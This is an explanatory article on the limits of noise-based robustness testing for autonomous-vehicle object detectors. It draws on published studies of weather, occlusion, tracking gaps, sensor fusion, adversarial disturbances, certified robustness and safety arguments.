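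Koopman, a co-author, presented related experiments in his 2018 slides as "synthetic equipment faults". On the slide showing Gaussian blur, he writes that defocus and haze are also a significant problem. Most of the team later wrote a journal article on the subject, *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (2021).

Depth-based haze requires stereo footage or another source of distances. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* describes a suitable dataset from NREC, with labelled stereo video of people in apple and orange orchards, filmed from a tractor and a pickup truck. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* accepts a map of distances but by default treats everything in the image as equally far away, so tests with the default setting will probably understate how many distant pedestrians a detector loses compared with nearby ones. The module's documentation recommends it for early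 screening, before more elaborate tests.

### Weather and partly hidden signs

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more recent detectors on images of a stop sign. They used the driving simulator CARLA to vary the weather and the time of day, hide part of the sign, or vandalise it. The five detectors, all trained on COCO, were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR.

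For each image, the researchers set any stop-sign score below 0.2 to zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.10 become 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.42, which indicates that the detectors disagree strongly. Both numbers are necessary because if fog hides the sign from all five detectors, every score is zero and so is the standard deviation, which on its own would look like perfect agreement.

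Poor light, such as from fog or a low sun, affected the detectors most. Hiding part of an object made the results less consistent, and combining this with bad weather lowered performance. The effects grew with distance, as the haze formula would predict. A distant sign also covers fewer pixels.

Fog and low sun mainly change broad areas of light and dark, so their importance fits the frequency analysis. But Vassilev and colleagues did not add pixel noise, so their study cannot show whether a noise test would have identified the same weak detectors. Most of their results also come from simulated images, which they checked only qualitatively against recordings from a test vehicle.

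In real conditions, noise often occurs together with other image changes. *Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2026) gives the example of a camera in low light, where the choice of exposure can produce strong noise together with either low contrast or defocus. Noise that is harmless by itself may matter in such a combination. If a pedestrian's margin is 0.12 and noise gives her score a standard deviation of 0.03, the margin is 4 standard deviations and noise will almost never cause a miss. If haze then lowers her score by 0.09, the margin falls to 1 standard deviation and the same noise causes a miss 16% of the time. Testing noise and haze separately would not reveal this, so adding slight noise to images that already contain mild haze is a useful extra test.

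### Size, position and appearance

Noise and fog leave the objects in a scene where they are, but detectors can be very sensitive to changes that alter the scene itself. In earlier experiments, for instance, pasting an object into a photograph changed detections elsewhere in the picture.

*ContextShift* shrank and rotated individual objects within their scenes and measured the effect on detection of those objects, averaged over several detectors. Shrinking increased the number of missed objects per image by 106%. Rotation reduced the number of boxes per image by 30% and had the lowest robustness score of the changes tested, 0.57 compared with 0.81 for shrinking. The number of false positives hardly changed, so the detectors mostly failed by missing objects.

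Noise tests give some indication of how a detector will handle smaller objects. Noise averages out less over small objects, so a detection that is already unstable has little margin if the object shrinks. Noise tests are less informative about rotation. A person who has fallen over covers as many pixels as before, but her outline may resemble little that the detector has learned. Adding noise to an image of an upright person doesn't change her orientation, so it cannot reveal this weakness.

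The same problem arises with unfamiliar appearance, such as the yellow clothing in Koopman's example. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (2026) presents SemProbe, a tool for testing such cases. The user marks part of an image, such as a hand, and chooses a change from a list. A generative model then redraws the marked area, and the tool shows the detections before and after. The paper gives these changes for a YOLOv10 detector with a threshold of 0.5:

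| Change | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-resistant glove on the hand | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Heavy sawdust | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Low light | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Motion blur on the hand | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Motion blur barely changed recall, while adding a glove reduced it by 27 percentage points. A tester who had tried only blur would have concluded that the detector was robust. The paper presents these numbers as representative examples, so they give little information about how often such losses occur. The generative model may also have drawn the glove badly, so the tester needs control edits and a final check on real photographs, as with the recoloured vests.

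A noise test can lead a reviewer to people in yellow vests only if the footage contains such people and the detector finds at least some of them. If nobody in the footage wears gloves, the test can't show that the detector has trouble with gloves.

### Measuring the overlap directly

A tester can check whether noise results predict haze results for a particular detector by doing the two-run comparison on the same footage, once with noise and once with mild haze, and counting the detections lost in each case. The comparison works just as well with mild blur.

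Suppose the baseline run contains 1,000 detections. Noise makes 50 of them unstable, haze removes 100, and 20 are in both groups. Haze then removes 40% of the detections that were unstable under noise (20 of 50) but only 8% of the others (80 of 950). The noise test therefore helps predict which detections haze will remove, but it misses 80 of the 100, so it can't replace the haze test.

Much of the overlap may come from detections that scored just above the threshold, so the tester should also check the 50 detections with the lowest scores in the baseline run. If haze removes 20 of those too, the noise test predicted losses to haze no better than the confidence score did.

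With structured changes, the tester also has to decide what the correct result is. If a van completely covers a pedestrian, for example, her box should disappear. If fog is so heavy that no human could find her either, a lost detection is not the detector's fault. The fog should therefore be light enough that a person can still see the objects, or the reviewer should check that they are visible before counting a lost detection.

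The table summarises what a tester can conclude if a detector's results hardly change under slight, independent noise.

| Type of change | What the noise result indicates | What it does not indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Other fine noise | Probably stable at similar strengths, especially if the noise is faint | Stability under much stronger or coarser noise |
| Blur and pixelation | Weak evidence of robustness, since noise also disturbs fine detail | How the detector copes once the detail is gone; results differ by type of blur |
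| Fog, haze and low contrast | At most that few detections are close to the threshold | Robustness to lower contrast, which can get worse as robustness to noise improves |
| Glare and uneven light | Very little, because noise barely tests broad changes in brightness | Whether bright or dark areas hide objects |
| Rain and snow | Possibly some tolerance of small specks | The effect of droplets on the lens, reflections or lost contrast |
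| Occlusion | Almost nothing | Whether the visible part of an object is enough to detect it |
| Smaller or more distant objects | Some spare margin if the object shrinks slightly | The distance at which the detector loses the object |
| Rotated or displaced objects | Almost nothing | Whether the detector recognises unusual poses and places |
| Unfamiliar clothing or objects | Nothing about appearances missing from the footage | Whether the training data covered them |

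## Whether a lost detection matters to the vehicle

A driverless car typically processes detections in several stages before acting on them. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a moving object, a fusion step combines the camera's objects with those from other sensors, and a planner decides whether to brake or steer. Any of these stages can make up for a lost detection or turn it into a driving error.

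*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) splits the probability of a crash caused by detection errors into three factors: how often the vehicle meets a situation where such errors could be dangerous, how often the detector then makes a harmful series of errors, and how often that series ends in a crash. A noise test provides evidence only about the second factor, and the flip rate alone doesn't measure how long each object stays lost.

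### Tracking and repeated misses

When a box disappears, a tracker keeps the object for a while and predicts where it should be. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more in a row lead to a crash. One lost box therefore makes little difference in such a system. At 10 frames per second, the 14 misses last 1.4 seconds, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 19 metres.

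The chance of such a long gap depends on whether the misses share a cause. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses a pedestrian in a given frame and the next two is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If instead it misses one pedestrian in ten in every frame because of their coat, and always detects the others, the chance is 10% for any number of consecutive frames.

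Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. The table compares three detectors that all miss 10% of frames. For the second, one in five pedestrians is a weak case with a 50% chance of being missed in each frame, and the rest are never missed. After the third misses one frame, it has a 90% chance of missing the next, so its chance of missing k frames in a row is 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1).

| Misses in a row | Independent | One in five is weak | Misses persist |
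|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 0.04% | 4.3% |
| 14 | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.001% | 2.5% |

A test that adds fresh noise to every frame resembles the second detector, because some pedestrians have small margins throughout but the noise does not carry over between frames. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) uses a model like the third, on the grounds that detection depends mainly on properties of the object and its surroundings, which persist from frame to frame. At the same loss rate per frame, nine-frame gaps are about 100 times as common for the third detector as for the second, so a test with fresh noise tends to understate how often lasting failures occur.

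Salay and colleagues make a similar distinction for errors in locating an oncoming car. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but a car surface that reflects poorly causes problems in every frame.

A tester can imitate a lasting cause by raising the threshold for the whole video, for example from 0.5 to 0.6, and then count how many consecutive frames each object disappears for. This has the same effect as a haze that lowers every score by 0.1. The method needs only the saved scores from the baseline run, but it assumes that the cause affects all objects equally.

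Losing a detection for less than half a second can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) studied vehicles that sense their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. On a highway, losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle ahead reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

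### From a gap to a driving error

Even a long gap in detection does no harm if the planner didn't need the object, and a planner can crash into an object that the detector found. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) investigated simulated crashes by DiffusionDrive, a network that turns sensor data into a driving path. In 95.9% of the collisions, DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user. The study counted a road user as detected if recall between 5 and 35 metres was at least 0.5, so some detections may have flickered in and out. But average recall was 0.91 within 15 metres, which suggests that lost detections did not cause most of the crashes.

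Better detection can still prevent collisions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two driving planners with the output of real object detectors. Given perfect information about the objects in view, PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of the drives and Diffusion Planner in 56.8%. Improving any of the three detectors tested helped PDM-Closed, mainly by reducing collisions. The same lost detection can therefore matter more to one planner than to another.

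*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) also finds that failures of the driving policy matter more than perception failures. In its model, a perception failure leads to an accident only if the policy also mishandles the same hazard. This combination is rare because the model assumes that perception rarely fails, so the result is weak evidence about a detector whose failure rate is unknown.

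Salay and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on a particular planner by injecting detection errors into simulated drives and counting the crashes. A tester could base these errors on the gaps found in the noisy run, removing the same kind of object for the same number of frames. Crashes alone may be too rare to compare two detectors. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), each version of the system had 2 to 8 preventable collisions in 465 simulated drives. The study also counted the times the vehicle should have braked but didn't, which is a more practical measure for small tests.

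### Component tests compared with driving tests

Two studies compare how altered sensor data affects individual components with how it affects driving. Neither tests a camera-based object detector.

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 image alterations from the literature and kept 32, including noise, blur, weather and colour changes. They used five strengths, with the highest just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene.

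The component test used SegFormer, which assigns a class to every pixel. The driving test used DAVE-2, which keeps a car in its lane by predicting steering and throttle commands. Neither model outputs bounding boxes. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each strength in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The table gives averages over the five strengths. Overlap is the IoU between SegFormer's regions and the labelled ones.

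| Change | SegFormer overlap | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise severely degraded SegFormer but rarely stopped DAVE-2 from finishing, while snow had nearly the opposite effect in Udacity. The two tests used different networks with different tasks, so this mismatch doesn't show that a component test fails to predict driving errors. Results for snow and contrast also differed greatly between the two simulators, although both used a DAVE-2 model. Even in successful drives, Gaussian noise in Udacity raised a measure of unsteady steering from 3% to 45%.

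Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, made a fairer comparison by testing the same systems on recorded data and on the road. Their Volkswagen Passat, which had five cameras and three LiDAR sensors, drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street with parked cars. They tried 72 changes to the sensor data, 41 for the cameras and 31 for LiDAR, but the road tests left out those that took too long to compute.

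The camera system was a network like DAVE-2 that outputs only steering commands. The LiDAR system detects objects, but it uses geometry instead of a neural network. It removes the ground from the laser points, groups the remaining points into clusters and draws a three-dimensional box around each cluster.

With the camera system, the car completed its route under the strongest Gaussian, impulse and speckle noise. Across all the changes, steering error on recorded images correlated moderately with failure on the road (0.56), but none of the five worst cases on recorded images were among the five worst on the road.

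The LiDAR result is closer to a noise test, because the team measured what share of the baseline detections survived each change. The correlation between lost detections and driving failures was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.61. Impulse noise left 96% of the detections intact on average, yet the car failed at all three strengths. Randomly thinning the laser points left 74% intact, but the car finished even at the highest strength.

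Brief gaps in detection may explain some of this. In the successful drives, the system detected vehicles within 5 metres at least 94% of the time, but Lambertenghi and colleagues saw detections briefly vanish and reappear. They suspect that even short gaps can cause a collision, though they don't report how long the gaps were. The study covers only one street and lists a single outcome for each setting, so chance may have decided some of the results.

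The team then retrained the steering network on altered images. The new version completed all 12 drives with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, glare or raindrops, while the original completed only one. Since the training images included many kinds of change, this result doesn't show that adding noise alone would have helped.

### Ranking lost detections by consequence

A reviewer with thousands of lost detections needs to know which to look at first. One useful measure is how hard the car would have to brake once the object reappears. For an object straight ahead that doesn't change speed, the required deceleration is

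a = v² / (2(d − vt))

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in, d is the distance and t is the reaction time. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a more general version that allows the object to accelerate, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. They take the highest value reached while the object is missing. Below 2 m/s² they call the miss safe, from 2 to 4 moderate, from 4 to 6 critical, and above 6 imminent.

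The table applies the formula to four invented cases in which a car drives at 50 km/h and films at 30 frames per second. Time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, both taken at the start of the gap.

| Lost object | Distance | Time to collision | Frames lost | Braking if seen at once | Braking after the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 40 m | 2.9 s | 45 | 2.7 m/s² | 6.4 m/s² |
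| Pedestrian in the lane | 40 m | 2.9 s | 3 | 2.7 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| Parked lorry in the lane | 90 m | 6.5 s | 60 | 1.1 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| Car ahead at 36 km/h | 30 m | 7.7 s | 45 | 0.3 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |

The first case is the most urgent. The lorry disappears for longer, but the car still has room to brake gently. Comparing the last two columns shows how much the gap contributed, which the braking value alone does not show.

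To rank the results of a noise test, the tester can:

1. Join the lost boxes of each object into gaps and find the longest.
2. Estimate the distance and time to collision at the start of that gap.
3. Calculate the braking needed at the end of it.
4. Sort the objects by this value, putting pedestrians and cyclists ahead of vehicles when the values are similar.

Object class matters because the same impact does more harm to a person on foot than to someone in a car. *EPSM* (2025) also considers how severe the crash following a missed detection could be, and combines this with time to collision.

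Kaul and colleagues need labelled positions and speeds, but a tester with unlabelled video can make rough estimates from the baseline boxes. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall whose box is 42 pixels high is about 40 metres away. If the box's height changes from h₁ to h₂ in time Δt at a constant closing speed, the time to collision is Δt / (h₂/h₁ − 1). For a box that grows from 40 to 48 pixels in half a second, this is 2.5 seconds. When boxes are small, an error of one pixel can change this estimate considerably.

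Whether a missed object matters also depends on its path. Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on nuScenes, a driving dataset, and rated 70% to 84% of the missed objects as safe. But about 90% of the missed cars they rated critical or worse were outside the vehicle's path, many of them more than 20 metres to the side. Their method checks whether two vehicles could physically meet but ignores lanes and road edges, so they recommend it for choosing cases to examine, not for certifying safety.

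*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by its distance from the vehicle, how close it will come and how soon. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) uses these weights to calculate a safety-weighted recall. If a nearby pedestrian has a weight of 0.9 and two distant parked cars have 0.1 each, a detector that misses only the pedestrian has an ordinary recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 18%.

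Added detections need a different measure because they can make the car brake unnecessarily. Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking demand by how long the false object persists. In one case, a false vehicle persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h.

A low rank means only that one miss was harmless. A detector that loses a person in a yellow vest at 60 metres may later lose another at 15 metres. The tester should therefore rank each failure mode by its most dangerous plausible case, in addition to ranking individual misses.

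### The sensor-fusion objection

When a camera misses a pedestrian, fusing its data with LiDAR or radar often helps. Abrecht and colleagues list fusion among the remedies for detections that come and go, but they also note that such detections make tracking and fusion harder.

Koopman replies in *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)* that the safety case for fusion often depends on sensors failing independently, and that successful fusion can hide evidence that they don't. If two of three sensors miss the same object, the car may still drive perfectly because the third one found it. The double miss is a warning, since the third sensor may also fail next time. He therefore recommends counting misses, false detections and wrong classes separately for each type of sensor, and also counting misses for each combination of sensors.

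For example, suppose that out of 10,000 pedestrians detected by radar, the camera misses 200 and LiDAR misses 200. If these failures were independent, both sensors would miss about 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 of the same pedestrians. If the log shows 60 joint misses, that is 15 times as many as expected, even though the fused system found every one of them. The log can't include people whom all three sensors missed, so finding them requires labelled data.

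Koopman applies the same reasoning to tracking. It may be harmless for a tracker to bridge one missed frame in ten if the misses are random, but not if they cluster around certain objects or places. He recommends recording how often the tracker has to bridge a gap and for how long. A noise test should likewise compare the camera detector's boxes before they reach tracking and fusion, because those stages may fill in lost detections.

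## What a detector can pass and still get wrong

A noise test compares two runs of the same detector, so it shows only the errors that differ between them. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both the recorded frame and the noisy copy, the test has no boxes to compare for her and reports no error. If the detector labels a litter bin "person" with high confidence in both runs, the test counts this as a stable detection.

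Suppose a tester labels 1,000 pedestrians and checks both runs against the labels:

- The detector finds 920 in both runs.
- It finds 30 in the baseline run but loses them under noise.
- It misses 50 in both runs.

The comparison flags the 30 pedestrians, all of whom the detector found in the recorded footage. It never flags the 50 that the detector missed in that footage, so someone who reviewed every flag would see none of the original misses.

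Noise would probably lift a few missed pedestrians above the threshold, but only those who scored just below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and a person in a yellow vest scores 0.05, noise has to raise the score by 0.45. If the score's standard deviation under noise is 0.03, that is a rise of 15 standard deviations, which will practically never happen. The test is therefore least likely to reveal the missed pedestrians with the lowest scores.

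The flags can still lead indirectly to some of these people through a shared feature, such as yellow vests, but only if some people with that feature score above the threshold. If the detector scores everyone in a wheelchair near zero, no flag will point to wheelchairs.

A detector can also be counted as robust on images it gets wrong, if it makes the same error with and without noise. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) counts any unchanged output as robust. By that definition, the detector in this example is 97% robust, because only 30 of the 1,000 results changed. If the output must also be correct, the figure is 92%.

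Some stable errors come from changes in the world. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally label their riders as pedestrians. A car that predicts motion at walking pace could then be wrong about where the rider will go. A detector can also label every object correctly while the car misinterprets the scene. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. The boxes may be the same, but at the portable sign the car has to wait until the worker turns it to "slow".

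### Finding errors that both runs share

The easiest way to find missed objects is to check neighbouring frames. If the detector finds a cyclist in frames 1 to 20 and again in frames 26 to 60, it probably missed her in frames 21 to 25. A reviewer can also trace an object back through earlier frames, because a pedestrian first detected at 15 metres may have been in plain view at 30. Neither check works if the detector never finds the person.

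A second detector can reveal some of those cases, since detectors with similar AP often miss different objects. Suppose the second detector finds 940 of the 1,000 pedestrians, including 30 of the 50 that the first one missed. Reviewing the boxes that only the second detector returned would uncover those 30 misses, along with some false detections.

Using the agreement between the two detectors to estimate how many people both missed can give too low a number. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of animals in both. Here the first detector found 950 people and the second found 940, with 910 found by both, so the estimate is 950 × 940 / 910 = 981 people in total. Together the detectors found 980, which suggests that they missed only one person, but they missed 20. The formula assumes that the detectors fail independently,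 and two detectors trained on similar images may both have trouble with yellow vests.

LiDAR and radar don't rely on the colours in a camera image, so they are more likely to miss different people than the camera detector does. If the LiDAR points form a person-sized cluster where the camera detector has no box, the frame is worth checking, though the cluster may be a post. Other sensors help less with a person hidden behind a van.

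Measuring how many people the detector misses overall requires labels. If it misses 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points if the cases are independent. But a random sample contains few examples of rare types. If one person in 200 wears yellow, a sample of 1,000 has about five people in yellow. Even if the detector finds all five, its miss rate for people in yellow could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

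The tester should therefore sample suspected groups separately. To find people in yellow, software can search the whole image for patches of that colour. Searching only inside the detector's boxes would leave out the people it missed. This approach still requires someone to suspect the group. Koopman compares rare road events to lottery prizes, because data on a million tickets would probably not include a grand prize. He argues that there are so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk matters, even though most will be missing from any dataset.

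### Random noise and deliberately chosen disturbances

Surviving random noise is also weak evidence that a detector can withstand a disturbance designed to fool it, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such disturbances can do when their total length is limited to 1.0. Noise with σ = 0.01, which people can hardly see, has a length of about 5.2 on an image of 300 × 300 pixels, more than five times that limit.

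The table shows AP at an overlap of 0.5 for FCOS, a convolutional detector, and for LipFCOS, a version built to react less strongly to small changes. KITTI contains street scenes, and LARD contains images of runways seen from approaching aircraft.

| Images | Detector | Clean AP | AP under the most damaging attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 |
| KITTI | LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 |
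| LARD | FCOS | 96.5 | 2.2 |
| LARD | LipFCOS | 88.8 | 37.4 |

LipFCOS limits the Lipschitz constant of most of its layers. This constant is the most a layer's output can change per unit of change in its input. In the linear model, it is the length of the weights, ‖w‖, so limiting it reduces the effect of both random and designed disturbances. The final layers that place the boxes have no such limit, so the results show resistance only to the attacks that Lébé and colleagues tried. A better attack might do more damage.

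A model that is robust to designed disturbances is usually robust to random ones too, but the reverse does not hold. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 image classifiers trained in different ways. In most cases, training on designed disturbances improved results against both kinds but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. Methods aimed at random noise preserved more of the clean accuracy but did worse against designed disturbances.

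Which result matters more depends on the purpose of the test. Zhao links worst-case robustness to security, where an attacker looks for a change that works, and failure rates under random disturbance to safety and reliability. Ordinary sensor noise is very unlikely to match a designed disturbance, so a detector that does poorly against attacks will not necessarily miss many objects because of camera noise.

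### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no disturbance up to a certain length, called the radius, can change a model's output by more than a stated amount. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, introduced the first one for object detectors. Their method, median smoothing, is a form of randomised smoothing:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to each.
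2. Pass each copy through a denoiser, which removes much of the noise, and then through the unchanged detector.
3. Line up the boxes from all the copies. The software groups them by class and by position on a 3 × 3 grid, then sorts each group by location.
4. For each edge of each box, return the median position over all the copies.

A disturbance of length ε shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ε. If ε is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a result that is common in one cannot be very rare in the other. Chiang and colleagues prove that, after any disturbance of at most this length, the median must lie between these two percentiles of the original values:

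lower = Φ(−ε/σ), upper = Φ(ε/σ)

The radius was ε = 0.36, so ε/σ = 1.44 and the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a pedestrian's box has a median position of 200 pixels, and these percentiles are 195 and 205. Then no disturbance within the radius can move the smoothed edge by more than 5 pixels.

The software next finds the worst box that these limits allow. If a box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall and each edge can move by 5 pixels, the worst case is a 30 × 90 box. Its overlap with the original is 2,700/4,000 = 0.68, which is above the usual minimum of 0.5. If each edge could move by 10 pixels, the overlap could fall to 0.40, and the box would get no certificate.

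The true percentiles are unknown, so the software must allow for sampling error. With 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence in each limit, it uses roughly the 100th smallest and 100th largest values instead of the 150th. About 148 copies would give some guarantee at this confidence, but the limits would be the most extreme values seen, and few boxes would pass. Extra copies tighten the limits without enlarging the radius. A larger radius requires stronger noise or detections that vary less.

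Chiang and colleagues tested three detectors on 5,000 COCO images. Certified AP is the accuracy the method guarantees under any disturbance within the radius.

| Detector | Ordinary AP | Smoothed AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

Smoothing reduced each detector's AP by at least a third, and the guarantee covers only a small part of what remains. The true robustness may be much better than the certified figure. When the team attacked the smoothed YOLOv3 within the radius, recall fell by only 1.1%. However, the attack used only five noisy copies to estimate each step, so a stronger attack might have lowered recall further.

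The method is also slow. A detector that processes 100 images a second would take 20 seconds for the 2,000 copies of one frame, or ten minutes for one second of video at 30 frames per second. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certificates for image classifiers typically need tens of thousands of noisy copies per image. Their method replaces much of this sampling with calculation and reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten, but they tested it only on classifiers.

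A radius of 0.36 covers only very small changes. An image of 640 × 480 pixels has 921,600 colour values, so brightening all of them by 0.01 is a change of length 0.01 × √921,600 = 9.6, about 27 times the radius. Recolouring a vest of 20 × 30 pixels by changing each colour value by 0.5 is a change of length 21, about 59 times the radius. The guarantee covers neither change, and fog or a van in front of the pedestrian would usually alter the image even more.

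Some later work certifies larger changes that can be described by a single number, such as an angle or a distance. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied median smoothing to simulated scenes in which the car ahead turned by up to 30° either way or stood between 10 and 15 metres away. They divided the rotation into steps of 0.1° and ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies for each step, 600,000 in total. The proof assumes that the image changes smoothly within each step, an assumption they checked by experiment.

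For each change, the table gives the share of 62 scenarios in which the system had a guarantee. "Found" means a confidence score above 0.8, and "well placed" means an overlap above 0.5 with the correct three-dimensional box.

| System | Sensors | Rotation: found | Rotation: well placed | Distance: found | Distance: well placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
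| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best result in every column comes from a system with both sensors, but combining sensors did not always help. For changes in distance, FocalsConv had no guarantee in any scenario, while even the camera system had guarantees in 27% of them. The smoothed version of SECOND placed the car well at every tested distance in 81% of scenarios, although the method could not prove it for any of them, so a figure of 0% doesn't mean that a system fails. All the scenes came from a simulator, and the camera images were only 64 × 87 pixels.

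Other certificates cover different threats or simpler tasks. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) covers patches that someone adds to a scene to hide objects. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) calculated limits on the overlap directly instead of sampling, and tested this on runways and handwritten digits. Lébé and colleagues describe certified defences for detectors as "still at an early stage" and note that such formal methods do not yet work for large detectors.

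A wrong answer can also get a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate guarantees only that the output will not change. They imagine a classifier that always chooses the same class with a probability of 0.75. All its answers would get certificates, however poor its accuracy. Chiang and colleagues avoid this problem in their certified AP by comparing the boxes with labels, but on unlabelled footage a certificate does not show whether the detector has found a pedestrian or a litter bin that it always classifies as a person.

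### When the test becomes a target

A noise test loses much of its value once developers start working to improve the result, because the score can change easily. When Chiang and colleagues added a denoiser to smoothed YOLOv3, its AP rose from 9.5 to 32.0. The detector was the same, so it would still fail to recognise whatever it had missed in a clean image.

The denoiser came from a model already trained for noise at σ = 0.25, the level used in the experiment. If a car uses such a denoiser on the road, the test should include it, and the improvement under that noise is real. But that improvement doesn't show that the detector has become better at finding people in yellow vests.

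The invented example of 1,000 pedestrians shows how misleading the flip rate can become. Suppose the developers try three changes:

| Version | Found in both runs | Lost under noise | Missed in both runs | Flip rate | Recall without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 920 | 30 | 50 | 3.2% | 95% |
| With a denoiser | 946 | 4 | 50 | 0.4% | 95% |
| With uncertain boxes removed | 920 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 92% |
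| Retrained on missed people | 950 | 30 | 20 | 3.1% | 98% |

A manager who chose the version with the lowest flip rate would get the worst of the four, the one that removes uncertain boxes. Its flip rate is perfect because it no longer finds the 30 unstable pedestrians. Retraining on missed people helps the most but leaves the flip rate almost unchanged.

Training a detector on the test's noise has a similar effect to the denoiser, and it can make the detector worse in fog. Doan and colleagues also argue that training with random noise over the whole image is not enough for robustness. They base this on finding that specially chosen noise in one half of an image can cause errors in the other half, not on a comparison of detectors trained with and without noise.

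Testers can reduce the problem by telling developers that the test includes slight noise but keeping its type, strength and random seed secret. A hidden test set might contain fine Gaussian noise, blotchy noise like that from a camera's processing, and coarse noise. A denoiser that removes only fine grain would do well on the fine Gaussian noise and less well on the other two.

The scenes should also be new, as in a trial of retraining. Each release needs some footage from places and days that the developers have not seen, with part of it labelled to check recall. Even a secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because the developers learn something from each result and adjust the detector. Reporting only the overall figures slows this learning, but the developers need the individual frames to fix errors. The tester can share those frames after the assessment and replace them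 before the next one.

### Noise results in a safety argument

A safety argument sets out why a vehicle is acceptably safe and gives evidence for each claim. Zhao emphasises that safety is a property of the whole system, including backups and human oversight, so a result for one model cannot establish it. A noise test can support a narrow claim, such as "At σ = 0.01, on 100 scenes of city driving, this version lost 1.5% of its pedestrian detections, compared with 0.3% in the control run", but not the claim that the detector finds pedestrians reliably.

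Even a narrow result may not apply to another service. Suppose the detector loses 1% of detections by day and 6% by night, and 90% of the detections in the test come from daytime footage. The overall loss is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. For a taxi service with half of its detections at night, it would be 3.5%. Zhao describes averaging robustness over a model's operating conditions as one step towards a claim about the system, but says that a rigorous method for the remaining steps is an open research question.

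ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the system has broken. Abrecht and colleagues explain that, in this standard, a triggering condition activates a weakness in a component, the component produces a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. For example, if a detector is poor at recognizing yellow vests, the sight of one could activate that weakness. The detector would then output no box for the wearer, and the vehicle might fail to brake.

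A noise test can help engineers find possible weaknesses and triggering conditions to investigate, which may turn an unknown dangerous scenario into a known one. The standard also requires developers to check that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. A low flip rate is poor evidence that it is, because the most serious unknown scenarios may be missing from the footage or cause the same error in both runs.

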